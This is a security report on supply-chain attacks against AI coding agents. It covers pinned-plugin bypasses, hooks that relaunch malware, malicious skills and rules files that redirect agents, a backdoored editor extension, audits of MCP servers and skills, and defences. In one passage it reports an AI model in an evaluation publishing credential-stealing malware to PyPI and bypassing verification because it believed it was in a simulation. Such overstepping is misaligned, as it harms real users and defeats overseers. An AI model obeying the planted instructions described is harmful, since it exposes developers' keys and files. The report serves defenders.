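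Application developers still have to do some security work that a framework can't. They know what input their application expects, so they can reject anything else before it reaches the framework. They decide which keys the agent's process holds, and keys left out of its environment variables can't leak from there. They also decide whether a server is open to the internet, and Sunkavally recommends placing such tools on an isolated network or behind a company's single sign-on system. Cyata adds that teams should check which version of `langchain-core` is installed, because other packages bring it in and a team may not have chosen it directly.

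Users can't respond to a flaw they haven't been told about. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reports Pillar Security's complaint that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, fixed a critical flaw without informing its users. Reporting a flaw can also be difficult. Horizon3 tried four channels in five days before Langflow's backer, DataStax, acknowledged its report, and the bug-bounty platform Horizon3 had used assessed the report only after the fix was finished. LangChain paid Cyata's researcher $4,000, but its earlier rewards had not exceeded $125, which gave outsiders little financial reason to spend weeks reading the core of a framework that many applications depend on.

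## How have plugins, skills and project files been used in real attacks?

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far, often before any known exploitation. Attackers have used the ordinary channels where developers get editor extensions, plugins, skills, packages and source code. Some of their attacks depended on getting a model to follow malicious instructions, and better models help only against these. Others used a setting that a program carries out automatically, or put conventional malware in an AI product's package.

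### What each channel checks

An extension marketplace supplies add-ons for an editor. Cursor runs its own marketplace, separate from Microsoft's. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) points out that an extension has the same permissions as the editor and its user. A malicious extension can therefore access local files and source code as soon as the editor loads it. Users depend on the publisher to protect its keys and on the marketplace's operator to keep the marketplace secure.

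Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a plugin marketplace as a catalogue file that lists where to fetch each plugin, often a Git repository. The catalogue's owner can pin an entry to an exact version. Without a pin, users get whatever is on the repository's main branch when they install, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Red Hat (2026) adds that nothing in a plugin runs in a sandbox, and that users consent only to the installation, not to the individual commands, scripts and MCP servers inside. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* explains that a plugin can also affect the choice of other software, because its skills may teach the agent how to manage a project's dependencies.

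In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Cursor's maker Anysphere and the web-hosting company Vercel published a shared plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). It packages skills and MCP server settings so that they work with different vendors' agents, which saves effort for honest authors and may also do so for attackers.

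Package registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let almost anyone publish a package, and they remove malware once somebody finds it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in which the isolation from the internet had failed. Instructions inside the fictional test environment mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model created the package, added code that stole credentials, got around PyPI's email and phone verification and published it. Its reasoning included the point that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it went on because it believed it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's defences removed it.

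The table summarises what protects users in each channel and one case where that protection failed.

| Channel | What protects the user | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extension marketplace | The publisher's keys and the operator's own security | An altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace |
| Plugin marketplace | Review by the catalogue's owner, and an optional pin | Four agents did not verify the pin |
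| Skill registry | Very little on ClawHub, which asked for a week-old GitHub account | Skills that made agents install a password stealer |
| Package registry | Account verification, and removal after discovery | An npm malware campaign that went unnoticed for about two years |
| Shared repository | Control over who can commit changes | The Miasma worm, in 121 repositories |

### How Plugin4Shell got around a pinned version

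A pin identifies a plugin version by its commit hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the contents. A company can review a version once, pin it, and expect every agent to install that same code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to enforce pins. The tools requested the pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it.

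Git lets a repository's owner give a branch a name that looks exactly like a 40-character commit hash. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can name a branch after the hash the plugin is pinned to, put malicious code on it and make it the default branch. When the agent requests the hash, Git uses the branch instead. The agent then installs the attacker's code and reports that it installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct version but then referred to it by a temporary label, `FETCH_HEAD`, and Git used a branch with that name instead.

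The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, for instance by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. AIR reports that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents, although its summary does not identify who did it. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker who controls the repository needs no further action from the victim.

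The remedy is a single comparison. After fetching a plugin, the agent works out which version is actually in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as one line of code. Digital Matters compared AIR's account of the fixes with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed in | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes omit it |
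| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog mentions verifying plugin versions, and AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

The flaw had no CVE when Digital Matters checked, so a company that relies on the CVE catalogue to decide when to update would have missed it.

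AIR's title claims that the flaw affected millions of agents, which is best read as the number of people who use these products. AIR says a marketplace could block the hash-named branch by accepting only hosts that refuse such names, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins stored on GitHub, probably a large share of all plugins, were therefore safe from this route in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Restricting hosts did not protect Gemini CLI. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it describes as unaffected. Two vendors' fixes confirm that the flaw was real, but no attack that used it is publicly known.

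### Session hooks and the Miasma worm

Attackers have already exploited the automatic settings that agents and editors read from a project. Datadog Security Labs cites three npm packages, listed as MAL-2026-3648 in a public catalogue of malicious packages, that put session hooks in Claude Code projects. Reopening an affected project ran the attacker's code again.

The hook also allowed the attack to persist after the malicious package was removed. Developers usually uninstall such a package when they discover it, but this leaves the hook in the project's settings. Trent notes that the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which spread through packages and repositories, survives uninstallation in this way.

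The Miasma worm, a member of that family, used the same idea on a larger scale in June 2026. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes one example, a change to mantine-datatable, an open-source project for displaying tables on web pages. The change was unsigned and listed GitHub's automation account as its author. Its title was about updating dependencies and included a marker that makes GitHub skip the project's automated checks. The change added six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth.

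That sixth file was the dropper, a program that unpacks and starts other malware. It was 4.3 MB of scrambled code. GitHub's code search does not index files above roughly 384 KB, so a search for the malware would find the small launcher files but not the dropper. Once unpacked, the malware looked for keys to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories that the attacker had created.

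Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of launcher, which were configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the package managers npm, Composer (for PHP) and Bundler (for Ruby). No repository in SafeDep's account had all seven. Each launcher contained the same short command, which the victim's own tools ran to start the dropper. In most cases, the editors and agents showed a trust prompt before running the command. The package managers could start the dropper when a developer installed the project's dependencies or ran its tests.

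Adding the extra launchers took the attacker almost no effort. A developer who doesn't use Claude Code may still open the project in Visual Studio Code, and one who refuses to trust the folder there may still install its dependencies. Coding agents therefore gave an existing kind of worm more ways to start, but Miasma would have worked without them. The repeated launch command also helps defenders. According to SafeDep, the dropper's encryption keys change with each build, which changes the file's hash, so a list of known bad hashes soon goes out of date. A reviewer can still notice a new settings file that runs a script.

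SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories, but not the people whose keys the Miasma worm stole. The worm also spread through ordinary npm packages, including a group published under Red Hat's name, so some of the thefts will not have involved an editor or an agent.

Trent summarises a separate case, an intrusion at a software provider that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a coding assistant's active session, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. Once installed, the package stole source code, repository secrets and GitHub access tokens. The attacker then released a Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm also poisoned a package that the company published, which led to a second infection. The attacker benefited from people's trust in the assistant's recommendation, but conventional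 malware carried out the theft and spread the infection.

### Attacks that needed a model to obey

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant, that contained code added by an outsider. The extension had nearly a million installations. The outsider had used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0. The code was supposed to start Amazon's agent without approval prompts and tell it, in plain English, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the code from running, and no customer's system changed. Amazon replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

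The outsider's code ran inside a trusted extension, or would have without the error, so it could have deleted files directly. The advantage of using the agent was that a scanner is much less likely to flag an English sentence as malware than a deletion command, but the model might have refused.

In early 2026, attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the OpenClaw assistant, in a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. According to Trent, the skills contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Trent also notes that traditional malware scanners often miss instructions written as prose. Researchers have since scanned whole registries for such skills, but these scans don't show how many people were harmed, and the number of ClawHavoc victims is unknown.

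Laboratory tests suggest that many agents would have complied. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports a study by Yang and colleagues, who gave two coding agents 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and between 71.6% and 74.0% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Users install skills for the agent to follow, so the model has as little reason to distrust a skill as it does a rules file. These rates may not hold for Claude Code or Codex.

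The planted AGENTS.md file is the best-described case of an attacker's text reaching a coding agent on someone's own machine. In Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026), Gal Weizman and Omer Samet describe how the company's monitoring software stopped a customer's agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the session had started. The 13 KB file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that, near the end, the file presented the installation as preparation for the user's task.

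Forever does not know how this file arrived, although the company's subtitle states that attackers are dropping such files "From the Web". David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, rightly separates the discovery from the later tests. Forever first built a web page that saved a file to the Downloads folder when the visitor clicked away from the page, without a browser approval prompt. The researchers then put the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex downloaded and ran the malicious package. The tests show that a website could have planted the file, but the customer or a program on the customer's machine could also have saved it.

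Codex followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of Forever's attempts and Claude Code in about half, as rulestack reports in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md, so an attacker no longer needs a separate file for each product. About half of Forever's customers had started agents in their Downloads folder, and their machines recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that nobody else has checked Forever's figures.

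OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the risk from downloaded rules files, although Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Operating systems already label files from the internet and use the label to warn people before they run a downloaded program. An agent could check for the same label and ask before it follows a downloaded rules file. The existing trust prompt helps less, because a developer who trusted the Downloads folder months ago has also trusted whatever arrives there later.

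### The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of that day, the added code collected details such as the user's name, the computer's name and its public internet address, and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to set up a way back in through SSH, a standard method of remote login. It added the attacker's key to the list of allowed keys, tried to turn on the SSH service, and opened an outgoing connection through which the attacker could return. Background scripts retried that connection about once a minute.

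The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension's main file, before the extension had finished starting. Hall, who analysed it for the Mac security company Phorion, found that the user did not have to click or type anything. No model was involved, so the attacker could have put the same code into an extension for colour themes. Claude Code's name mattered because many developers install that tool.

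Published accounts of the incident disagree on several points:

| Account | Versions | People affected | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's first notice, 29 October | 2.1.313 | At most 5,000 | macOS and Windows |
| Hall, 30 October | 2.1.313 | No figure | macOS, Linux and Windows |
| Cursor's revised notice, 30 October | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | No figure | macOS and Windows |
| BleepingComputer, as Bot Mutiny reports it | 2.1.313 | Up to 5,000 | Not stated |

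Cursor's revised notice, which survives in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, is the best guide to the versions. In it, Cursor notes that it had updated the technical details and clarified the affected versions. Cursor had first listed the altered Windows file as 2.1.313, but the revised notice lists that file under 2.1.312 and a different file under 2.1.313. Anyone who had searched their company's computers only for 2.1.313 needed to search again.

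The figure of 5,000 came from Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) credits it to the news site BleepingComputer and notes that Cursor's notice gives no number, which was true by 1 November, after Cursor had removed the figure. Cursor has not explained the removal, but it may have become unsure of the count after identifying a second version. "At most 5,000" is therefore an early upper estimate from the company with the best data, and the real number could be somewhat higher or much lower.

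Hall mentions Linux because the malicious code contains instructions for it, but Cursor found altered packages only for macOS and Windows, so Linux users probably never received the code. The evidence suggests that only Cursor's copy of the extension was compromised, although Hall's title calls this a compromise of the official extension. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), Cursor found no sign that Anthropic's own distribution was affected, and an Anthropic employee publicly said the same. Cursor has not published how the attacker got in, but it replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace afterwards, which suggests that the attacker broke into Cursor's systems.

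The backdoor mostly failed. Turning on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension seldom had. Hall also found a programming error in the Mac version, which tried to turn on remote login only if a status check returned text containing the word "Off". For an ordinary user, the check returns an error message instead, so the code skipped the step. On Windows, the extension tried to use a command program that Windows does not normally have.

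Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to machines where this step failed, but that is true only if remote login (SSH) was already off. Hall warns that the backdoor was ready to use on any Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login, as some developers do to reach their machine from elsewhere. Cursor worked with the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, so the connection no longer works. Affected users still have to remove the attacker's key and the background scripts, because uninstalling the extension leaves both in place.

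### Which kind of attack has done the most harm

The table groups the incidents by what had to happen for each attack to succeed. It includes the unauthorised Cline release, in which someone used a stolen key to add an unwanted program.

| Incident | What the attack needed | Documented reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A model that obeyed | Nearly a million installations of the extension | None, because the code failed |
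| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | A model that obeyed | Victims not counted | Malware that steals passwords and wallets |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads, October 2026 | A model that obeyed | One machine | None, because monitoring blocked it |
| npm packages with session hooks, 2026 | An automatic setting | Three packages; victims not counted | Attacker's code ran in each session |
| Miasma, June 2026 | An automatic setting or a package installation | 121 repositories | Theft of cloud, npm and GitHub keys |
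| Cline, February 2026 | Installation of the package | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted but legitimate software |
| Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | Installation of the extension | At most 5,000 people, by Cursor's first count | Computer details sent out; backdoor mostly failed |

Attacks through automatic settings have done the most documented harm, and Miasma caused nearly all of it. The unauthorised Cline release, which installed legitimate software, and the malware in Cursor's marketplace may have reached more machines, but they did less harm to each one. Stolen cloud and publishing keys are worse than a stolen list of computer names because a thief can use the keys to enter other systems and infect more packages.

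This ranking depends on counting Miasma as one attack. Three of its seven launchers were files for package managers, which attackers were abusing long before coding agents existed. Nobody has published how many thefts began with an agent's hook and how many with an ordinary package installation. If the ranking counted only agent settings, the documented harm would be smaller and might not exceed that of the Cursor incident.

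Attacks that rely on persuading a model have done the least known damage so far. ClawHavoc is the most likely exception, since its malware was capable of serious theft and nobody has counted its victims. These attacks are also harder to count, because an agent that obeys a planted file may leave only a session log on one person's computer. Miasma, by contrast, left public changes in 121 repositories that anyone could search for. Forever found its case because the agent tried to install a package already on a list of known malware.

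## What have audits found, and how far can their counts be trusted?

Audits examine many products, servers or files with one method, whether or not anyone has attacked them, so they don't depend on attacks being noticed, as lists of incidents do. The audits of 2025 and 2026 reported that anywhere from well under 1% to more than 40% of items were dangerous, sometimes for the same kind of file. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted as dangerous and how many of their findings they checked.

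### The Takedown study of eight coding agents

In September 2025, Lee and colleagues published an audit of eight widely used coding agents, which they call A1 to A8 because vendors were still handling the researchers' reports. Four were extensions for Visual Studio Code and four came with their own editors. The researchers recorded the messages between each agent and its model, triggered its tools with standard test requests, and studied the program code where they could get it.

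The audit found that all eight agents had at least one route by which an outsider's text, such as a web page or a file name, could reach the model's prompt. This doesn't mean the model obeyed the text or that an attacker could take over all eight. Some routes also depended on the user. A6 had only two routes, file contents and folder listings, and both required a further step, such as approving a read. A1, by contrast, sent the model the folder listing and the file on the user's screen without asking.

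Whether such text could do harm depended on each agent's other weaknesses:

| Agent | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|
| A1 | Could turn off its own approval prompts by editing project settings; missed a second command after a line break |
| A2 | Read files outside the project; could overwrite MCP server definitions; could leak data through diagrams |
| A3 | Let the model decide whether a command needed approval; could call tools the user had disabled |
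| A4 | Read and wrote files outside the project; fetched web pages without approval; approved any command line that contained a permitted command |
| A5 | Followed links in the project to files outside it, as most of the others did |
| A6 | None in its command checks; it had no file tools |
| A7 | Ran commands without approval by default; read files outside the project |
| A8 | Missed a second command after a line break; could call disabled tools |

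The researchers combined such weaknesses to run arbitrary commands in five agents, and in four of them they could also steal files from anywhere on the machine. The attacks worked with default settings and without anyone approving the harmful steps, but the developer first had to do something ordinary, such as have the agent fetch a web page. In A2, for example, an issue on a code-hosting site led the agent to read an API key from outside the project and draw a diagram. The diagram included an image address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the key. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often they would succeed.

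The study's count of 15 security issues is a poor guide to which agents were safest. Five of the issues were in A4 and none were in A7, even though A7 ran commands without approval by default. This is probably because Lee and colleagues left out issues that vendors considered intended behaviour. Two of the 15 had received CVEs and fixes. Because the study doesn't name products or versions, readers can't check what has happened to the rest.

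### Scans of MCP servers

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a scanner called SCAN-MCP to check 10,121 MCP servers. SCAN-MCP uses a language model to generate possible ways for an attacker's input to reach a dangerous operation, then uses ordinary code to discard the implausible ones. The scan produced 27,123 reports, nearly a third of which involved a combination of tools. For example, one server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. An attacker could use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a script, then run the script with the first.

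The researchers then tried to reproduce all 150 of SCAN-MCP's reports from a random sample of 100 servers. They succeeded with 124 (83%), and some of the others failed only because a login or storage service was unavailable. On the same servers, they confirmed only 27 of 141 reports (19%) from Semgrep, a general code scanner, and 70 of 191 (37%) from a Tencent tool. Yet the Tencent tool found 43 real flaws that SCAN-MCP had missed, so a scanner with a high confirmation rate can still miss flaws.

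*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 server repositories and reported only 106 flaws, about one for every 376 repositories. It looked for three kinds of flaw, ignored tools whose purpose is to run commands, and counted a flaw only after a prompt had led an agent to trigger it with a visible effect. This result is compatible with the earlier one, which counted suspected flaws rather than working attacks.

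In an accuracy test, VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, or 7.7%. This understates the scanner's miss rate, because the flaws in 67 of those servers were ones it had originally found. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%.

Both teams started from source code, whereas Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers running on the public internet and reported 68 flaws. The evidence for these flaws varied in strength. For one, it was a response time of 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth login, but a server that offers only public data may not need a login, and others may use a different kind. Such counts also go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

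### Scans of skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces as vulnerable. Two researchers labelled a sample of 200 by hand and found that 52 of the 60 flagged skills were vulnerable by the study's definition. That definition includes malware, careless code and anything that could enable harm, such as a dependency without a fixed version number. Only 5.2% of all the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a larger study that counted only confirmed malicious skills, found 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%.

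Results also differ between scanners. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and compared the results of several scanners, which flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

The researchers then checked whether flagged skills fit the projects they came from. A skill that connects to a database looks less suspicious in a project about that database. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A language model did most of this checking, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two people reviewed 18 of the projects and considered all of them harmless, but a sample that small cannot rule out a malicious share of up to about 15%. The check also excluded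 ClawHub, the registry hit by the ClawHavoc campaign, because its skills aren't tied to GitHub projects.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied the ClawHub registry, whose automated review had classed 25,504 of 67,453 skills (38%) as suspicious and 206 (0.3%) as malicious. Three scanners supplied evidence for these verdicts. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The scanners were looking for different things. VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 72.8% of the malicious skills. SkillSpector, which evaluates a skill's instructions and the access it requests, flagged only 6.8% of the malicious skills but 75.3% of the suspicious ones.

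The earlier ClawHavoc report, which Koc and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, a much higher share than at the end of May 2026. ClawHub had grown in the meantime and had presumably removed many of the malicious skills, so both figures may have been right at the time.

### The gap in rules files

Researchers have examined far fewer rules files for attacks. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 of Cursor's older rules files to learn how developers use them, and read 65 closely. Risky security practices made up about 1.5% of the passages they categorised. A sample of 65 is too small to reveal a rare attack, because if one file in a thousand were malicious, a random sample of that size would contain none 94% of the time. Two thirds of the 12,110 files had not changed since someone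 added them, so a poisoned file could probably last a long time.

The main scans compare as follows:

| Study | Sample | Scanner | Flagged | Checked or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 MCP servers | SCAN-MCP | 27,123 reports | 124 of 150 reproduced by hand |
| Sun, Kang and colleagues | 39,884 MCP repositories | VIPER-MCP | Counted only confirmed flaws | 106 by automated attack |
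| Padilla | 414 live MCP servers | Corvus | 68 reportable flaws | 19 advisories public, 49 still confidential |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | SkillScan | 26.1% | 52 of 60 flagged skills in a hand-labelled sample |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills collected | Several | 3.8% to 41.9% | None of 18 projects judged malicious by hand |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | Three, plus an automated verdict | 38% suspicious, 0.3% malicious | No human labels released |
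| Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues | 12,110 rules files | None | No scan for attacks | 65 rules files read by hand |

### From a suspicious pattern to an exploited flaw

A suspicious pattern is text or code that looks dangerous but may be harmless. For example, a skill that reads a secret key and sends it over the internet may be stealing the key or using it to log in to the service the skill was written for. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of a library of research skills, reports that eight of 11 skills with a critical finding fitted a known kind of false alarm, in which a skill uses its own key to reach its own service. Searches for suspicious phrases can be even less reliable. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for typical injection wording, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, including many security discussions.

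A reproducible flaw, meaning one that somebody has triggered, is much stronger evidence, but the conditions of the test still matter. Zha and colleagues assume that the attacker can call the server's tools, which may not be true of a server that runs only on its owner's laptop.

A CVE shows that an organisation with the authority to assign one has accepted a report. Some reproducible flaws never receive one. Plugin4Shell, for example, had no CVE in September 2026. A malicious skill doesn't get one either, because it is an attack, not a mistake in somebody's software.

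An exploited flaw is one that attackers have used against real targets, as they did with several flaws in Langflow. Very few of the findings in these scans are known to have been exploited. Companies deciding what to fix first should give exploited flaws the most weight, but it would be reckless to wait for an attack before fixing a reproducible flaw.

### How the choice of sample and settings changes the result

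Auditors often choose popular products or projects. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the most users, but the results may not apply to less popular ones. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) collected 480 skills and 480 rules files for testing by searching GitHub projects in order of popularity, and acknowledges the resulting bias. By contrast, most of the older Cursor files in the Leiden study by Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues were in small projects with a single maintainer.

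Counting items separately can also make one cause look like many. All 480 skills in *Beyond the Payload* came from three projects, and 373 came from one of them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub reflected a few large campaigns, so although each skill is dangerous to download, the count overstates the number of attackers and methods. The eight GitSpawn findings in coding agents likewise came from the way Git reads settings inside a project folder.

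The results also depend on whether an audit counts skills or projects. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of the skills in one marketplace had been flagged by at least one scanner. When they counted a whole project as malicious if any of its skills had been flagged, the share rose to 45.9%. Among projects with heavily installed skills, it reached 61.4%. Counting by project raises the share even though the skills are the same, because a project with fifty skills has more chances to be flagged.

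The approval setting can matter just as much. AIShellJack ran with every approval prompt turned off, while the Takedown study used default settings, so its results better reflect an ordinary installation. Turning approvals off doesn't produce a high count by itself. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents running without approval prompts and with a neutral rules file crossed an unguarded boundary in only 4 of 60 runs.

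### Who gains from a high or low count

Many auditors work for companies that sell protection. The security company Snyk reported critical problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, a figure that Liu and colleagues repeat. Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, another security company, but they describe attacks as rare, at about one in 3.3 million GitHub items. *ClawHub Security Signals* has authors from NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and from the foundation behind ClawHub.

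Other people gain from low counts. Registry operators want users to trust their skills, the maintainers of a skill library want to explain away alarms, and a vendor can avoid work by calling a flaw intended behaviour. Academic researchers also benefit when their own scanner beats its competitors. Two of the teams above tested Cisco's MCP scanner in different configurations and reported poor results. Zha and colleagues rejected both of its reports, while Sun, Kang and colleagues found that it flagged 32 of 130 harmless servers and missed 95 of 130 flawed ones. Cisco's engineers might have configured it differently.

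A finding can be true even when the auditors have an interest in the result. Readers can give it more weight if the auditors release their tools and data, as most of these teams have, or if a vendor fixes the flaw. A percentage from a private scanner, published without examples, deserves much less weight.

### Testing the claim that every product failed

For the IDEsaster research, Ari Marzouk tested more than ten AI code editors and found at least one working attack in every one. The products were not independent of each other, because many of them share Visual Studio Code's editor. If they had been independent and chosen at random, ten failures out of ten would have been enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of all such products were vulnerable.

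The 24 CVEs from that research are a fair measure of how much repair work was needed, but not of how many different mistakes the vendors made. In the three cases that Marzouk explains in detail, ten CVEs correspond to only three editor features, although each CVE represents a product or version that somebody had to fix. The research is strong evidence that vendors had overlooked a shared problem in 2025, but it doesn't show that the products were equally dangerous or that they remain vulnerable.

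### What a rising number of CVEs means

Counting CVEs for MCP software requires judgement, because raw search results can include several times too many records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and found only 24 real MCP flaws among them, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes another search that returned 116 records, of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers.

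The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. For their accuracy test, Sun, Kang and colleagues gathered 63 suitable MCP server flaws with CVEs from public databases. Their own scan then led to 67 more, which more than doubled the collection even though no server had become less safe. Counts also depend on what vendors disclose, so a vendor that reports its flaws openly can look worse than one that fixes them quietly. OpenAI published three CVEs for three Git settings in Codex, while Cursor fixed a comparable flaw without publishing an advisory.

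A rising total shows that researchers are finding more flaws and that users have more updates to install. It also gives a minimum for how many flaws existed. To learn whether coding agents are becoming less safe, researchers would have to run the same tests on successive versions and account for how many people use the agents and what the agents can now do. None of the audits described here did this.

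Nakibly and Babo's study comes closest to showing a reliable trend, but it covers GitHub posts rather than the agents themselves. They used the same method to check every new public issue and pull request from June to September 2026. Findings of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. Much of this growth came from projects that use hidden markers to coordinate their own agents, which grew fivefold as a use of hidden text over the same period.

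## Which defences work, and where do they stop?

The most dependable defences limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. They work whether the attacker got a model to follow malicious instructions or planted a setting that a program runs. Vendors' design changes can close one route of attack completely but leave others open. Review, scanners and attack-resistant models only make a successful attack less likely.

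| Defence | What it guarantees if it has no flaws | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable environment without credentials | Malicious code finds no keys and no other projects | Files the developer copies out |
| Restricted network access | Programs reach only permitted addresses | Data sent through a permitted site |
| Narrow tool permissions | The agent cannot take certain actions | Programs that the harness, editor or Git starts |
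| Organisation-wide settings | A project cannot loosen the settings they cover | Other tools; developers who administer their own machines |
| Loading nothing before trust | Refusing trust prevents execution | Everything after the user accepts |
| Approval tied to exact content | A change brings a new question | Whatever an approved program downloads |
| Review of each action, by a person or a classifier | Nothing | Harmful actions that look routine |
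| Scanners | Nothing | New wording; large numbers of false alarms |
| Models trained to resist injection | Nothing | Rules files; settings that run without the model |

Agent sandboxes have had security flaws too, so the first guarantees also depend on prompt updates.

### An environment with nothing to steal

A disposable environment is a virtual machine or container that a developer creates for one project and deletes afterwards. If a hook starts malware there, the malware finds no cloud keys, browser passwords or source code from other projects. This protects against undiscovered attack routes too, because it doesn't depend on how the code started.

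Vendors' cloud services work in a similar way. Anthropic runs each hosted Claude Code session in its own virtual machine and keeps the developer's GitHub token outside it. The session gets a limited substitute and can push changes only to the current branch. In Codex's cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase installs the project's dependencies with network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This keeps the secrets from a manipulated model, but a malicious dependency that runs code during installation could still steal them, because both the secrets and the network are available then. An environment for an unfamiliar project should therefore have no secrets configured.

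The agent still needs a credential to reach its model. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. A separate API key with a low spending limit would reduce the loss. For Claude, the key should also belong to a workspace with no files, since Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gives access to the whole workspace.

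The protection also doesn't cover folders that the environment shares with the developer's machine. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that changes an agent makes in a shared project folder appear on the host immediately, including changes to Git hooks, editor tasks and CI workflows. Docker recommends reviewing them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. A developer who opens the folder in an editor on the host before reviewing the changes may run the attacker's task there.

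Isolation takes effort, which is probably why many developers don't use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing every project may be unrealistic, but it is worth the effort for a stranger's project.

### Limits on the network and on tools

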